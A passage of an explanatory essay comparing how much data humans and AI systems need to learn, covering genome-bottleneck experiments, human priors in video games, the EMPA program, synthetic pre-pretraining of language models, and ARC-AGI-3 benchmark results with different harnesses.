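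A genome that evolved on the photographs also helped a network learn to read house numbers. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* suggests that a small genome acts as regularisation. It can't store every detail, so it keeps simple circuit patterns that a network can reuse for other tasks.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that a small genome can supply only general settings, but they don't show how much a human genome contributes. The tasks were simple, and none tested whether an inherited starting point lets a network learn from less text.

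Zador also argues that people may not learn much better than other apes, and that humans succeeded because speech and writing pass on knowledge that the genome can't hold. That may be right about human history, but it doesn't help much in comparing people with language models, which read far more human writing than any person does and still seem to need more of it.

### Hiding the clues in a game

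Experiments with video games give a better idea of how much prior knowledge helps. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They redrew the game in several ways to hide familiar clues while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. They also made one version in which ladders worked differently. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

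| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects look misleading, such as monsters drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Background disguise, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
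| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these kinds of visual clue hidden together | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key or a spike does mattered less than two more general assumptions: that anything that stands out is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies show signs of both within their first few months. These assumptions could be innate or learned very early.

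In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The people who quit would probably have taken longest, so 20 minutes may understate the effect.

The slowdown from 1.8 to 20 minutes is about elevenfold. If people had a thousandfold advantage over a machine at this game, these clues would explain about a third of it on a logarithmic scale. But players in the hardest version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers played a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, they found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

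The comparison with a machine used a smaller game because the full one was too difficult for the learning programs of the time. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the smaller game with ordinary graphics and 6,500 when the graphics hid what the objects were. A program that explored out of curiosity needed about 4 million actions with either version. Hiding those clues reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining gap could come from prior knowledge that people could still use with the new graphics, or from something else.

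Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed the goal was to reach her and went straight to her. They missed hidden rewards on the way, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that assumes objects and goals

Another test is to give human-like priors to a machine. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a program called EMPA with prior assumptions about games. These are that games contain objects of different kinds, that some objects move or chase things, and that contact between two objects can have effects such as pushing or destroying one of them. EMPA's priors also include the rule that the player wins or loses when the last object of some kind disappears.

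EMPA tracks which sets of rules would explain its observations. To learn more, it plans how to bring together kinds of object that it hasn't yet observed touching each other. It then uses the most likely rules to simulate its next moves.

These assumptions greatly reduce what the program has to learn. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible games, but about 125 yes-or-no answers could identify the right one if each answer halved the possibilities. A learner that assumed nothing would have to find out what every key did in every arrangement of the screen. A screen of just ten squares, each black or white, has 1,024 arrangements, so with five keys the learner would have 5,120 separate facts to learn.

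Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so people couldn't recognise a key or a monster. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the number completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games and higher than people's on about two-thirds. A standard deep-learning agent was more than 1,000 times less efficient than people on 45 games.

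EMPA matched people without anything like a brain's worth of synapses or an unknown learning rule. But it had two advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also described games in the same language their designers used to write them. The researchers note that the approach might do less well in a world that doesn't fit its assumptions so closely.

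The deep-learning agent was also a weak baseline, since it was still exploring at random when most people had finished. More recent agents learn faster without such specific priors, as EfficientZero V2 did in the two-hour Atari test. EMPA therefore shows that priors can be enough to match people on simple games, but not that they are necessary.

EMPA failed on many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves. So the assumptions seem to help partly by guiding which data a learner collects.

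One LessWrong commenter objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system, so it's irrelevant to why deep learning needs so much data. Another replied that ordinary methods do well when given human priors and people do badly without them, which suggests that the human learning algorithm isn't special. The experiments support that reply for short games, but they don't test it for language.

### Head starts for language models

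A trained language model has priors too. Suppose its prompt contains three made-up words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, then a fourth word alone. The model will probably continue by reversing the fourth. Its parameters don't change, and it has never seen those words, but its training has made "spell it backwards" one of the more likely explanations for the pattern. Like the forager, it learns from a few examples because it has already acquired the prior from a great deal of data.

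A model can also acquire some useful priors without reading any text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on changing patterns in a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell has one of ten values, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. Each training sequence follows a different random rule, so the model has to work out the rule from earlier patterns to predict the next one.

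The models trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. Even counting the pattern tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters reached the same loss up to 1.6 times faster than one trained only on ordinary text. The patterns also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which let a model use earlier parts of its input.

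The code that generates the patterns is short, so a genome could in principle store something similar. But the head start saved only about as much data as doubling the size of a compute-optimal network would, according to the Chinchilla scaling law.

The advantage also turned out to be fragile. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and at first got a similar result: the patterns lowered the loss by about 0.06. They then changed the random values that represent each token at the start of training. This lowered the ordinary model's loss by about 0.09, and the patterns no longer gave any advantage.

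Further experiments tested several kinds of artificial data with total computation held fixed. Training on these patterns never gave a lower loss on text than spending the same computation on language, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the alternative was to repeat them.

The patterns did help when there was little text, a case that matters for comparison with children. With only 50 million or 100 million tokens, a first stage of training on patterns or nested brackets lowered the loss when it was added to the usual language training. The benefit remained with better starting values but was gone by a billion tokens. We would expect it to fade under Bayes' rule, since a prior matters less as data accumulate.

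Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly lost their ability to predict the patterns once they began learning language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve their language. An innate prior in the brain might be harder to overwrite, so the small benefit here doesn't show the limit of what evolution could achieve.

### The cost of one more skill

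Patel argues that a model that has read much of the internet still learns a new skill less easily than an educated person does. If he is right, priors don't explain the whole human advantage. He says AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, while someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The experts write sample answers and marking schemes, and explain their reasoning. One job he mentions is converting old documents into polished Word files.

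Part of the reason is that trial-and-error training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, it will need about a thousand attempts on average to get one success to learn from. Training on examples from experts raises that chance, so companies buy a lot of them.

The Stanford experiment with Llama 3.2 gives some measured support. Even its data-saving version used 4 billion tokens (about 3 billion words) of mathematical text to improve a model that had already finished its general training. That is about 15 times as many words as a person hears and reads on all subjects combined by adulthood.

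But neither example shows how little data a model could learn from. Llama 3.2 is small, and companies want a skill to work reliably for millions of customers with different documents. They will keep buying training examples as long as the improvement is worth the price. Patel's argument would be stronger with a test in which people and models learned the same new skill from the same material.

### People and models on unfamiliar games

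ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, comes close to such a test. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gives no rules or goal. Players have to work out both by trial and error, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep back for testing.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score that compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. The formula squares the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. A model scores zero on a level it can't finish.

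At first the results seemed to support Patel. People had solved every game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51% in March and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July.

Much of the problem was the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the main change was to let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks them against everything it has seen and uses them to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% without any change to its parameters. The method is much like EMPA's, but the language models had to work out what the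 objects were.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in December.

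Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness software for the higher September score. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows how much the harness matters. But people remember their thinking from one move to the next, so it seems fairer to compare them with a model whose harness lets it do the same.

So a trained model can now learn a small, unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person needs. This is good evidence that priors explain much of the human advantage on short tasks. The score counts neither the trillions of tokens the model was trained on beforehand nor the human player's childhood experience. It also excludes computation, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game.

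Patel's claim could still be true of skills that take people weeks or months to learn. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can keep everything it needs in its notes and input, and its parameters stay the same. A person who learns a trade keeps the skill and goes on improving. Companies still train a model on large numbers of examples to build a comparable skill into its parameters, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test how many examples the model would need.
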